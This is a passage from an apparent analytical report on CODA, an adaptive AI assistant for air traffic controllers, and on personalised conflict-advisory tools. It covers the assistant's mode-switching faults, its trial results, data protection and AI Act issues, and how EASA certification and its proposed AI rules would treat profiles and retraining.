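Veyrié and colleagues describe an episode in which several aircraft are about to enter a sector while two coordination actions and a routine information message are pending. They leave the weights and thresholds open, so the numbers below are invented. Both weights are 0.5. CODA moves up to Light at a score of 2 and to Strong at 2.5, after 30 seconds in each case. It moves down from Strong at 2 and from Light at 1.5, after 60 seconds.

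| Time | Traffic, now/predicted | Tasks | Mental state | Overall score | Mode after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 2.0 | Light |
| 10:04 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3.0 | Strong |
| 10:15 | 2/1 | 2/2 | 2/1 | 2.0 | Light |

Just after 10:00, the screen shows a transponder code change as a card between the controller's column and the assistant's. The controller approves it and the card moves across. By 10:04 the aircraft have arrived, and the sensors and prediction model rate the controller's mental state as medium now and high soon, with enough confidence for CODA to act. CODA switches to Strong and assigns the next code change to the assistant. The controller sees which flight is affected, a brief reason such as high predicted traffic and task load, and a veto button. If the controller does nothing, the assistant takes the task, but the controller can reclaim it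 until a defined commit point. The controller remains responsible for keeping the aircraft apart throughout.

### Two faults in the published rule

Because *S* is the highest of the three scores, one index is enough to change the mode. If traffic and task load are both low but the sensors wrongly indicate, with high confidence, that the controller is badly strained, *M* alone raises *S* to 3 and switches CODA to Proactive-Strong. Veyrié's team describe a more cautious approach, in which a high *M* supports escalation when traffic or tasks also indicate demand. Requiring two raised indices would match that description better.

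The other fault appears when the sensor fails. CODA can enter Light without a mental-state estimate, but the published transitions also send it from Light back to Manual when the estimate becomes unavailable. If an electrode comes loose in heavy traffic, CODA drops from Strong to Light and then to Manual, withdrawing help while the controller is busy. After another 30 seconds, the traffic score returns it to Light. If the software keeps treating the missing estimate as a reason to return to Manual, CODA switches between the two modes until traffic eases. Hysteresis does not prevent this, because the traffic score stays the same. The prototype may well handle this differently, but an assessor would have to check.

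The rule is small enough that a computer could test every case. Six values with three levels each give 729 combinations, and three starting modes, with confidence either sufficient or not, bring the total to 4,374 cases. Sequences of events and timers would need further tests.

Veyrié and colleagues also compress the 729 combinations into a decision tree, to make the policy easier to explain and review. With their example depth of four, each decision uses at most four of the six values. To help tune the policy, they collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about what CODA should do in a given state. Those judgements show what people find plausible, which is a weaker test than measuring whether the resulting switches help.

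### What the three exercises found

The first exercise, planned for December 2023, was an online workshop with experts to settle the concept and scenarios. The second, planned for October 2024, was a small real-time simulation of a Madrid sector to test the predictions of mental states. Cañas and colleagues varied the traffic in simulations with expert controllers and recorded verbal and physiological responses. They conclude that their results "partially validate" the model's initial parameters.

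The third exercise tested the whole system in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025, with four controllers from IFATCA. They spoke to simulated pilots by radio while traffic built up steadily, fell away or came in two sharp peaks. Because of technical constraints, the team simplified the prototype so that it moved whole flights, rather than individual tasks, between the controller and an AI assistant. At one of its two levels, the controller approved each proposal. At the other, flights moved automatically but the controller could take them back. The controllers therefore did not try the three-mode task rule described above.

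Bonelli reports better vigilance and situation awareness, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the flights the AI was handling. CODA's website nevertheless lists workload among the improvements. The exercise showed no measurable gain in throughput or cost efficiency.

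Four controllers are too few to prove much. If CODA had no effect and each controller were equally likely to do better or worse with it, all four would do better one time in sixteen. Repeated runs with the same four controllers add no data about how others would perform.

The project aimed to move from technology readiness level 1 to level 2. CODA's research plan defines level 1 as having observed and reported basic principles, and level 2 as having formulated a concept or application. CODA had a promising prototype, but reaching level 2 requires no proof that the system is safe or that it works in a real control room. According to the plan, the evidence on performance would be only qualitative.

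### Checking the sensor and the inference

A sensor has to give a usable signal through a whole shift while the controller talks and moves, and it has to report its own failure. These are ordinary engineering problems, but it is much harder to establish whether the signal reflects the mental state that the software infers from it. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that many things besides mental state affect physiological measures, that some effects appear late, and that studies disagree about others.

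Stress and vigilance also can't be measured directly to check an estimate. CORDIS's *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*, a list of the project's public documents, describes the physiological indices as the way to validate the predictions. Agreement between the indices and the predictions is encouraging, but both could be wrong in the same way. An assessor would also want evidence that the estimates predict something observable, such as late handovers or missed calls.

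Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded in 50 of every 1,000 minutes, and the detector catches 80 per cent of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of the others. It will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30 per cent of its alarms will be right. These rates are invented, and CODA's developers would need to publish the real ones before anyone could judge the system.

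A miss matters more on a quiet night, when *M* may be the only sign of a drowsy controller, than in heavy traffic, when the traffic score raises the mode anyway. Even a correct reading could lead to the wrong response. *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, lists overload and underload as separate states, but the rule combines everything into a single measure of need for support. CODA would therefore take some tasks away from a bored controller, who may need more, as it would from an overloaded one, who needs fewer.

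People also differ in their resting heart rate and brain activity, so the estimates probably need a personal baseline. Even with the same switching rule for everyone, a given heart rate could then change the mode for one controller but not for another. The provider would have to control each baseline as configuration data, and someone would have to decide how long it stays valid. Bonelli suggests going further, with automation that adapts to each operator's cognitive limits instead of using fixed thresholds. CODA would then adapt to the individual controller as well as to changes during a shift.

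### The moment of switching

A correct switch can still come at a bad time, for example while the controller is waiting for a pilot to read back an instruction. The prototype that Veyrié's team showed to controllers allowed five seconds for a veto. The controllers called this much too short and suggested ten or fifteen.

They also wanted five or six minutes' notice of mode changes, and found three minutes uncomfortable. Such notice is hard to give if the change depends on a forecast of the controller's mental state. In the Madrid trial, predictions of workload and fatigue were reasonable, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and tended to stay static. Longer waiting times make the mode steadier but delay help in a sudden peak. Marsman and colleagues want CODA to avoid frequent changes, and note that the maximum frequency still needs scientific backing.

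The handover of work from CODA back to the controller also needs testing. Marsman and colleagues propose that CODA should never hold so much work that the controller could not safely take it all back if the system failed. An assessor could test this by switching CODA off without warning at the busiest point of a simulation.

### Data protection

CODA's research plan assumes that employers can monitor controllers in real time, but notes that use in practice depends on privacy and other non-technical matters. A control centre would have to address these first.

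Estimates of stress and fatigue from brain and heart signals would probably count as health data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids processing such data unless a specific exception applies. Volunteers in a simulation can give explicit consent, but regulators generally doubt that employees can consent freely, because it is hard to refuse an employer. A control centre would more likely need a basis in national employment law or a collective agreement, with safeguards for staff.

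Stored decision profiles, such as the individual models described in the previous section, are usually not health data. They are still personal data if the employer can link them to a controller, and the GDPR's definition of profiling explicitly includes predicting someone's performance at work. The employer has to state a purpose, collect only the data needed for it, and give controllers access to their data on request. It would probably also have to assess the risks to staff before starting. Deleting the name from the file would not make a model anonymous if it is built to imitate one known person.

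Certification relies on archived versions and evidence, but the GDPR allows a provider to keep personal data only for as long as necessary. Somebody therefore has to set a retention period for the model of a controller who has left, and for the recorded decisions used to build it.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, which can include brain and heart signals. Systems that exist only for scientific research are exempt, so the ban is a problem for an operational CODA but not for the experiments.

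The Act's preamble classes fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. It says the definition of emotion recognition excludes, for example, systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The example does not include controllers, but the same reasoning fits them. Workload and vigilance are less clear because the Act does not mention them, though they look more like cognitive states than emotions.

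The safety exception is harder to apply to stress. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets the exception narrowly and states that it does not cover general monitoring of stress levels at work. A developer could still argue that detecting acute stress in a controller protects aircraft and so falls under the exception. That argument is stronger if the software uses the estimate for a few minutes to offer help and then deletes it than if it keeps a record of who was stressed during each shift.

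The simplest answer may be to leave stress out. CODA's stress predictions were among its weaker ones, and three former controllers told Marsman and colleagues that some stress is beneficial. Dropping stress would take little away from the system and remove its largest legal doubt.

A system outside the ban can still be high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category includes AI that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal characteristics and AI that monitors their performance. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, regardless of what EASA's proposed AI rules add for aviation.

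### When a profile becomes a staff record

CODA can log each mode change with the index that caused it. Veyrié and colleagues consider this a strength because investigators can then reconstruct what happened. The same log would show how often each controller needed help. Decision profiles carry a similar risk. Guleria's data showed controller B's unusually long detours, and a manager could easily use such figures to rank controllers.

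European law on occurrence reporting generally protects staff from reprisals by their employer over what an occurrence report contains, except in cases of wilful or grossly negligent conduct. A continuous log of a controller's physiology is not such a report. Controllers have a legal duty to stop work and notify their employer if they doubt that they can work safely, so after an incident, a record showing that the screen displayed "FATIGUE" and the controller carried on could become evidence against them, even if the reading was a false alarm. A provider could reduce these risks by keeping raw signals at the workstation, deleting them after the shift, and agreeing with staff that managers may not use the logs for appraisal or discipline.

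### What controllers asked for

IFATCA was a partner in CODA and supplied the controllers for the final trial. This gave controllers a say in the design, but it is not independent scrutiny, and it does not mean that IFATCA has agreed to let employers monitor its members in live operations.

Eight experienced controllers, all instructors, gave more detailed views in Veyrié's workshops. They saw value in delegating routine tasks, but complained that they could not see what CODA was doing. They did not want to lose time checking it, and they warned that heavy use would erode their skills. They preferred a simple fatigue alert, with more detail available on request, to a constant display of their mental state. They also suggested alerting the supervisor to overload or fatigue. That could bring relief quickly, but it would give someone with authority over the controller an inference about the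 controller's condition.

The developers accepted much of this. Early in the project, Marsman and colleagues assumed for the time being that controllers could not override CODA, but Veyrié's later design includes approval, veto and reclaim. In response to the complaint about the five-second limit, the team added a requirement for a longer or adjustable one. They also recommend gradual introduction and moderate use to preserve skills. Their answer on monitoring mainly covers what the screen should show. They made the supervisor alert a requirement but did not settle who may keep or use the information behind it.

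## How European law approves control-room equipment and changes to it

The tools described so far are research prototypes, so no authority has had to decide how to approve one. EASA's AI rules are still proposals. Its outline for them, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists the regulations on control-room equipment, air traffic services and controller licensing among those EASA intends to amend. For now, a personalised conflict-advisory tool would have to meet the existing rules.

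Suppose the tool has three parts: software that all controllers share, a runtime check that blocks any advisory that breaks fixed safety rules, and a profile for each controller. The profile is a file of trained parameters that fits the advice to that controller. It changes only when engineers replace it.

### Which approval the tool needs

Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety, sets essential requirements for air traffic equipment. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* (2023) provides three ways to show that equipment meets them. The strictest applies to equipment that helps keep aircraft apart.

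| Approval | Equipment | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Controller–pilot communications, and equipment that supports air traffic control in separating aircraft or preventing collisions | EASA |
| Declaration of design compliance | Ground-to-ground communications, navigation and surveillance | A design or production organisation that EASA has approved |
| Statement of compliance | Other equipment, such as systems for weather information or traffic flow management | The service provider, or an approved organisation at its request |

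A conflict-advisory tool would almost certainly need a certificate, even though the controller separates the aircraft and the tool only makes suggestions. EASA's *Air Traffic Management / Air Navigation Services (ATM/ANS) ground equipment*, a collection of answers to common questions, treats even electronic flight strips, which display and record flight details, as equipment that supports separation. Garcia-Chico (2025) presented EASA's proposed guidance on borderline cases in *Information Session on NPA2025-06*. Under that guidance, collision warnings and monitoring aids would need a certificate, while tools that put arrivals and departures in an efficient order would need only a statement of compliance.

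The proposed guidance concentrates on equipment whose failure or malfunction would immediately interrupt or degrade the service. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that controllers can manage without an optional adviser if it goes blank, but not if it shows a dangerous heading.

CODA probably needs a certificate rather than a statement of compliance, even though it takes over only non-critical tasks. One of these tasks, changing a transponder code, involves an instruction to the pilot, and equipment that supports controller–pilot communications needs a certificate. When one product has several functions, the strictest approval applies to all of it.

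### From application to certificate

The manufacturer first needs EASA's approval as a design organisation under Regulation (EU) 2023/1769. It then submits a certification programme that describes the design, "including all the configurations to be certified", along with its intended use and limitations and the planned tests.

EASA responds by setting the certification basis, the list of requirements that the tool must meet. Most come from EASA's detailed specifications, which include general requirements that apply even to types of tool with no specific requirements. One general requirement is that certified air traffic service equipment must record and replay operational data. To replay a personalised advisory faithfully, the provider would need the profile in use at the time.

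If a design has novel features that the specifications do not adequately cover, EASA must add special conditions. A personalised adviser would surely have such features. EASA could, for example, use these conditions to set a minimum test for every profile without waiting for its AI rules. EASA then decides how closely to check the manufacturer's evidence, based on the tool's novelty and complexity, the consequences of a fault and the manufacturer's experience. The resulting certificate lists operating limitations and has no expiry date.

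The requirement to describe all configurations is difficult to apply to a personalised tool, because the manufacturer cannot supply profiles for controllers who have not yet joined. The manufacturer could instead describe a range of profiles by fixing the file format, the model structure, the training procedure and the tests that each profile must pass. The European Commission's regulation does not specify whether such a description is enough.

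The manufacturer also could not easily leave profiles out of the certified product. EASA lets manufacturers define the product's boundaries, and they can leave out supporting infrastructure such as servers. A certified product may also contain uncertified extra functions, provided they do not interfere with its intended use. But a profile determines which advice the controller sees, so it is hard to present as either infrastructure or a harmless extra.

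### What happens when the design changes

EASA must approve changes to certified equipment, except those the manufacturer may handle itself under an approved procedure. That procedure must separate minor changes from major ones, and EASA expects to be notified even of minor changes. If a change is so extensive that the whole design needs investigating again, the manufacturer must apply for a new certificate.

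EASA's *NPA 2025-06* (2025), a proposal to amend the guidance on equipment approval, would make this system more explicit. As Garcia-Chico explains, manufacturers would describe in advance the minor changes they expect, so that the original approval could cover them. Each design would have a unique part number, and EASA recommends using brackets in the number to show minor changes. A major change would lead to a new certificate, while an anticipated minor change would need only a revision of the manufacturer's declaration of the product's design and performance.

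This could suit personalised tools well. A manufacturer might list "new profile with the same model structure, training procedure and acceptance tests" as an anticipated minor change. Some medical regulators approve update plans in advance in a similar way. But Garcia-Chico does not mention trained models, and EASA might decide that new parameters can change the tool's behaviour too much for the change to count as minor.

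Consultation on the proposal closed in January 2026. EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025), which would update the detailed specifications themselves, was open for comment until March. By early November, EASA's *Agency Decisions* listed no decision adopting either. EASA also plans a second round of guidance with more detail on minor and major changes, on a tentative schedule that runs into 2028.

Until 12 September 2028, a provider can put new separation equipment into service without the certificate if it issues its own statement of compliance, under the national authority's oversight. After that date, the equipment counts as certified unless EASA finds that it does not meet the requirements. EASA has until September 2030 to check.

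This concession does not cover later changes. Once the transition ends, only an approved design organisation can change the design of such equipment. If retraining a profile counts as a design change, a control centre whose own engineers retrain profiles would need that approval or have to send the work to the manufacturer.

### The control centre's safety assessment

Before a provider can use a new tool, even a certified one, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) requires the provider to notify the national authority of the change to its functional system and assess whether the change is safe. The assessment covers the equipment, procedures and people involved, how they interact, the move to the new system, and what happens when part of that system fails.

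The provider identifies the hazards, sets safety criteria and analyses the risks. It then has to argue, with evidence, that the service will meet the criteria and continue to meet them. It must also specify what it will monitor after the tool enters service.

Each safety criterion sets a measurable limit, either on the risk itself or on a related measure, known as a proxy. For example, losses of separation are too rare to measure in a short trial, so a provider might use the share of conflicts still unsolved two minutes before separation would be lost. Normally, meeting the criteria must indicate that the service will be at least as safe as before. The provider must justify any exception, for example by showing that later improvements will offset a temporary reduction in safety.

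An average across controllers can hide a profile that works badly for one of them. Suppose that 1 per cent of conflicts remain unsolved at that point without the tool. If, with the tool, the figure stays the same for 19 controllers but rises to 5 per cent for the twentieth, and all handle equal numbers of conflicts, the average rises only to 1.2 per cent. The regulation lets providers distinguish risks by type of operation and class of stakeholder but does not require a separate criterion for each controller, so an assessor of a personalised tool should ask for one.

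The authority must review a change when the argument for it is likely to be complex or unfamiliar and the possible consequences are serious enough. EASA advises authorities to consider new functions and technologies when deciding whether to review. The authority would probably review a first personalised tool, and the provider could not put it into service until the authority approved it. It is less clear whether the authority would have to review a later change to one profile.

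#### When a change needs notifying

Barkat's technical note for French providers, *Notion de changement apporté au système fonctionnel d'un prestataire de service*, tries to define which changes count. Providers who take the word "change" too literally will swamp the authority with notifications of changes that have no effect on safety, but if they take it too loosely, important changes will go unnoticed.

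Barkat suggests asking whether a change could create new safety requirements, alter existing ones or undermine the evidence that a requirement is met. If it could do any of these, the provider probably has to notify the change. The provider does not have to notify maintenance foreseen in the manuals, but it still has to track the configuration and may have to update its safety evidence.

Maintenance normally restores equipment to its specified state, but retraining is meant to change how the tool behaves. A provider that wrote six-monthly retraining into the maintenance manual would therefore be stretching the meaning of maintenance.

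Other countries may classify changes differently. Romania's civil aviation authority, AACR, does not examine one class of routine changes, although providers must still notify it of them. Two control centres in different countries could therefore face different paperwork for loading identical profiles.

### Evidence for the software

The provider's safety case needs software evidence as well as the manufacturer's approval. EASA wants this evidence to come from a known version of the software and "a known range of configuration data". Because the data can cover a range, the provider need not produce a separate program for every permitted setting of a personalised tool.

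It is harder to say whether a profile counts as configuration data. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 482/2008* defined configuration data as data that adapts a generic software system to a particular use, and included such data in its definition of software. Under those definitions, a profile would be both configuration data and part of the software. The regulation is no longer in force, but EASA based its current software guidance on it.

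EASA lets providers choose an industrial standard to base their assurance process on. The obvious choice is ED-109A, the European equivalent of the ground-software standard DO-278A. A provider could instead use ED-153, a European standard for air navigation software, but EASA advises against combining provisions from different standards. The supplements to ED-109A cover formal methods, object-oriented programming and model-based development (where a "model" is an engineering description of the software), but none covers models trained on data.

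ED-109A covers adaptation data, which customises a system for a particular site. It follows DO-178C in letting engineers verify a data file separately from the program under certain conditions. The program must accept every file that fits the defined format and handle faulty ones safely. Engineers must be able to manage the file separately and verify all the behaviour that results from its contents. A neural network or a forest of several hundred decision trees could easily meet the earlier conditions, but engineers would struggle to verify all the behaviour it produces.

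The runtime check could reduce the burden, because EASA allows different assurance levels for different parts of a system if the provider can show that they are independent. The profiles could then get a less strict level than the check that guards them. But if both rely on the same trajectory prediction, one error could make the profile suggest an unsafe turn and the check approve it. If the provider cannot show that parts are independent, EASA's guidance assigns them all the level of the most critical one.

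### The controller's training and licence

Regulation (EU) 2015/340 governs the licensing of air traffic controllers. A controller's licence contains a unit endorsement, which authorises work in a particular sector or group of sectors. The controller earns it by completing training at the unit and passing an assessment. The endorsement lasts up to three years, and the unit's competence scheme sets minimum working hours, refresher training and further assessments.

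When the safety assessment of a change shows that controllers need new knowledge or skills, the unit must arrange conversion training. Introducing an advisory tool would almost certainly require this training, which should cover when to distrust the tool and how to work when it fails. Like the equipment rules, the licensing rules do not distinguish between a colleague's profile, a group profile and the controller's own.

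New licensing rules will not fill this gap soon. EASA's *ED Decision 2026/004/R* (2026) supports changes intended to harmonise the results of initial training, raise standards for instructors and assessors, and allow more virtual training. The stated aims do not include personalised tools. Countries have until January 2029 to update their training, according to Airport Industry-News' *EU implements regulation to introduce competency based virtual training*.

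### Adaptation data and user preferences

Control-room software is already customised in two ways. Adaptation data describes the local airspace, including sector boundaries, routes and radio frequencies. Much of this data changes on a 28-day cycle, without a new design each time. User preferences let controllers choose the brightness of the display or the layout of flight labels, and the system may restore these settings when the controller logs in.

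A profile only partly resembles a sector boundary or a display preference. Engineers can compare a sector boundary with the official chart, but no document specifies what a correct profile should contain. Unlike a display preference, which normally changes how information looks, a profile changes which manoeuvre the tool recommends.

The adjustable separation margin suggested by MAHALO's results would fit existing practice much better. If a controller could choose any value from 6 to 10 NM in steps of 0.1, there would be only 41 settings. Engineers could run every test conflict at each setting, and the certificate could state the whole range. Changing from 7 to 8 NM would then look like a routine adjustment, even though it affects the advice. Engineers cannot test every combination of values in a profile with thousands of trained parameters, but they can test its advice on a large sample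 of conflicts.

### Three changes to a profile

The table shows how these rules apply to three events that a control centre would face regularly, assuming the tool already has its certificate and the transition period has ended.

| Event | Equipment | Control centre | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new controller's profile is loaded | Routine setting or minor change if the certificate covers a range of profiles; otherwise no clear answer | Routine if existing evidence and an approved procedure cover it; otherwise notifiable | Unit training and an endorsement, with or without the tool |
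| A profile is retrained on six months of data | Probably a change to the software, but no clear answer on whether it is minor; a new design if it needs complete reinvestigation | Notifiable unless existing evidence and an approved procedure cover retraining | Conversion training if the safety assessment finds a need |
| A controller moves to another sector | No change unless the certificate limits where the profile may be used | No clear answer if the original assessment did not cover the combination | An endorsement for the new sector, if the controller does not already hold one |

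#### Loading a new controller's profile

Loading a new profile looks like the simplest case because the shared program stays the same. If the certificate defines a range of acceptable profiles and the new one passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer has a good argument for treating it as configuration data. If the certificate covers only the profiles tested at the start, the new one falls outside it. No rule determines which approach EASA must accept.

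EASA makes the provider that runs the control centre responsible for notifying changes to the functional system under its approved procedure, even when the manufacturer classes the equipment change as minor. By Barkat's test, the provider could treat the new profile as routine if the safety case already covered every profile that passes the tests. If the evidence applied only to named profiles, a new one would undermine that evidence.

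A controller still training for the sector has not made enough independent decisions there for the system to build a personal profile. The unit would have to start with a group profile, or none, and introduce the personal one later. The licensing rules require an assessment before the controller works alone, but not another when the unit introduces the personal profile.

#### Retraining on six months of data

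Retraining replaces parameters that people already rely on. EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-ATM/ANS.OR* (2023) treats equipment as modified when its hardware or software changes. The boundary between software and data is unsettled, so it is unclear whether this covers a retrained profile, but the cautious reading is that it does. On that reading, the provider would need a release form from the manufacturer confirming that the equipment still complies before the changed system enters service.

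New data alone might amount to an anticipated minor change. Adding advice on level changes to a tool that previously advised only turns would be much harder to call minor, because it alters what the tool does. The provider would have to compare the new profile's advice with the old one's and check that the safety evidence still held. A regular procedure for this could satisfy the national authority, but is not guaranteed to.

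Repeated retraining can gradually reduce safety without any single assessment detecting it. Suppose each update makes the chosen safety measure 2 per cent worse, too little for the tests to detect. After ten updates, or five years, it would be about 22 per cent worse. Under the regulation, a provider compares the service before and after a change, so one that always uses the previous profile as its baseline could approve every update. An assessor should therefore also ask for comparisons with the originally approved profile. EASA's proposed AI rules would bar profiles from retraining themselves in service, which would leave no fixed version to compare.

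#### Moving to another sector

A controller's profile may become less reliable when the controller moves to another sector, even if none of its parameters change. This could happen if, as Guleria's results suggest, part of the style the profile learned is really knowledge of the old sector.

EASA also treats equipment as modified when its use changes, but only if that use forms part of the detailed specifications or a stated limitation. If a certificate restricts each profile to named sectors, the controller therefore could not use it in another sector without further assessment. Without that restriction, the move might not count as a change under the equipment rules. A manufacturer that states its tool's limits carefully could face more formalities than one that leaves them vague. EASA could avoid this by making a list of approved sectors a special condition for every profile.

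Barkat notes that a change in operating context can invalidate the assumptions behind a safety assessment, which suggests that the provider should check the profile in its new setting. But providers move qualified controllers between sectors as part of ordinary rostering and do not usually notify these moves. Some controllers hold endorsements for several sectors and may change sectors during a shift. The simplest safeguard would be for the tool to switch to a tested group profile whenever the controller enters a sector that the personal profile does not cover. The provider could include that fallback in its original safety assessment, so that each later move would be a routine setting.

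## EASA's proposed AI rules and their bar on learning in service

Existing law leaves it unclear how EASA would classify a retrained profile, but EASA's proposed AI rules clearly bar a certified tool from retraining itself while controllers are using it. The proposed rules do not rule out a tool with a different model for each controller, provided that every model is frozen. Most of their other requirements seem to assume a single model that everybody uses, so it is not obvious how they apply to personal models.

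### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

In most fields, the EU's AI Act applies directly to the companies that make or use high-risk AI. In aviation safety, it applies indirectly through Article 108, which amends the basic aviation regulation. The European Commission must take certain requirements of the Act "into account" when it writes detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components. This covers rules on aircraft design, drones, air traffic service providers and their equipment. A safety component is one whose failure would endanger people, which probably describes a tool that could show a controller a dangerous heading.

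The requirements, set out in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act (Chapter III, Section 2), cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission only has to take them into account, so it can adapt them to aviation.

None of these articles bans online learning, so the bar on it is EASA's choice. Article 15 allows for systems that keep learning in service and requires their developers to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later inputs. Article 10, on data, calls for developers to check for harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, links this passage to EASA's own ethics assessment.

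The Act makes some allowance for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, changes that the developer set out at the first assessment do not trigger a new one. But Article 43 lies outside Section 2, so aviation rulemakers need not take it into account.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation. One change would postpone the AI Act's high-risk requirements, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as staff management and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The December 2027 date matters for a system like CODA, which may fall directly under the Act's employment provisions. The timetable for a conflict-advisory tool depends much more on when EASA and the Commission finish the aviation rules.

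### What the proposal covers

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, intended first for the fields listed in Article 108 and possibly for others later. The specifications are generic, and a second proposal is to connect them to the regulations for each field, including those on control-room equipment and air traffic services. The first proposal therefore does not yet cover how a manufacturer would get a conflict-advisory tool certified.

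120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide written for drone operators, goes through the main clauses. The scope clause admits systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It excludes four things:

- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that learn online
- hybrid AI with a high safety impact
- AI tools that verify other systems without an independent human check

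According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal is also limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with the answers attached, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without answers. Reinforcement learning is to be covered later. The proposal would therefore cover Guleria's chain of random forests, which was trained on controllers' recorded decisions, but not MAHALO's optimised model or Guleria's reinforcement learning agent, even though developers could freeze those two before use.

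The exclusion of catastrophic failures is harder to apply. An advisory that turns one airliner towards another could contribute to a collision, but only if the runtime check missed the error, the controller accepted the advisory, and later defences also failed. Whether the tool is in scope depends on how much credit the assessor gives those defences, including the controller's review, which personalisation may weaken.

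For systems in scope, the applicant rates the severity of each hazard from H1 (involves deaths) to H5 (no effect) and estimates its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together determine an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. The scale leaves out AL1, the top level in DO-278A. This omission appears to match the exclusion of catastrophic failures.

The exclusion of hybrid AI probably does not cover the design in the previous section, which combines a trained profile with a rule-based runtime check. Hybrid AI mixes machine learning with logic- and knowledge-based AI, in which a reasoning engine draws conclusions from stored knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a commentary on EASA's latest concept paper, explains that EASA distinguishes such systems from ordinary programs whose rules engineers have written by hand. A check that calculates the predicted separation and compares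 it with 5 NM is an ordinary program. Replacing it with a reasoning engine might take the whole tool out of scope.

### Which AI level a conflict adviser has

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. The table applies its levels to versions of a conflict tool.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person take in information | Highlights two aircraft that may conflict |
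| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Advises a heading, which the controller must execute |
| 2A | Decides or acts towards the person's goal, under supervision | Sends the heading by data link unless the controller vetoes it |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Agrees with the controller who will solve which conflicts, and solves its share |
| 3A | Acts with full authority, with a person able to step in | Separates the traffic and alerts a remote controller if it needs help |
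| 3B | Acts with no person involved | Separates the traffic alone |

The tools in MAHALO and Guleria's experiments belong at level 1B, because nothing happened until the controller chose a solution. CODA's Proactive-Strong mode, which takes over a task unless the controller objects, looks like level 2A, although it handles only non-critical tasks. The first proposal does not cover level 3.

Personalising the advice does not change the tool's level. The tool also stays at 1B if a controller accepts 98 per cent of its advisories within two seconds, because the controller still has full authority on paper. This is a weakness of the scale. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that people may trust AI too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. An assessor could test for excessive trust by inserting safe but clearly inferior advisories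 into simulator sessions and recording how many each controller accepts.

Moving up a level could also delay approval. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035. That forecast may be too pessimistic, since the first proposal already covers level 2. Still, a manufacturer that wants early approval has good reason to leave the final button press to the controller.

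### What the bar on online learning rules out

EASA told Halldale that it does not permit "continuous or online learning during operations" in certified environments. Developers are to train models offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes, while the organisations using the models monitor their performance in service. EASA presents this as a temporary limit that allows innovation within manageable boundaries.

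The bar on learning in service follows from the rule that software evidence must come from a known version. A set of frozen personal models can satisfy that rule, and the tool can load the right one at login. None of the exclusions in 120magl depends on how many models a tool contains or whose decisions trained them.

State-dependent adaptation could also be allowed if the switching rule stays fixed, as it does in CODA. The proposed human-centred design requirements even include dynamic task allocation. A physiological baseline that updates itself during the shift would be more doubtful, because the software would be adjusting its own parameters to new data.

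#### Frozen models with a memory

A frozen model can still adapt its advice to a controller. For example, one tool that advises on separation margins might store a margin for each controller and adjust it slightly after every conflict. Another might use a frozen model that takes the controller's last 50 margins as input and calculates a suitable one. The two could give identical advice throughout a shift, although only the first changes a stored parameter.

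If EASA bars only changes to parameters, manufacturers can get round the rule by building systems that learn through a stored history in the input. An assessor should therefore treat that history as part of the system by limiting its length, including unusual histories in the tests, and recording the history behind each advisory. A test that starts every conflict with an empty history would miss how past interactions change the system's advice.

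The bar can also be too strict. Suppose engineers have tested all 41 settings of the adjustable separation margin described earlier. Software that moved the margin between 6 and 10 NM by itself could never reach an untested setting, but it would still be learning in service. Caution is reasonable even here, because a margin that changes without warning could surprise the controller and nobody would have tested the sequence of changes. As a compromise, the software could suggest a new margin for the controller to confirm, which would make the change much closer to an ordinary user preference.

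#### Offline retraining can still create a feedback loop

Once a tool is in use, the controller's recorded decisions partly reflect the tool's advice. Suppose a controller working unaided would choose a 9 NM margin, and the tool advises 7 NM. The controller accepts four out of five advisories and changes the rest to 9 NM. The average margin in the log is then 7.4 NM, so a profile retrained on the log would advise about 7.4 NM. Its developers could easily conclude that the controller prefers narrow margins.

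Freezing the model between updates slows this loop but does not stop it. Article 10's wording is more useful here than Article 15's, which addresses feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn in service. Developers could exclude accepted advisories from the training data, but the remaining cases would then over-represent situations where the tool did badly. If the safety assessment allows it, it would be better to withhold the advisory in a random sample of suitable conflicts and learn from what the controller does unaided.

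Frozen profiles also go out of date. If engineers release a new profile every six months and need three months to train and approve it, the latest decision used to train the current profile is between three and nine months old. That delay matters most for newly qualified controllers, for whom the group profile could be the better choice.

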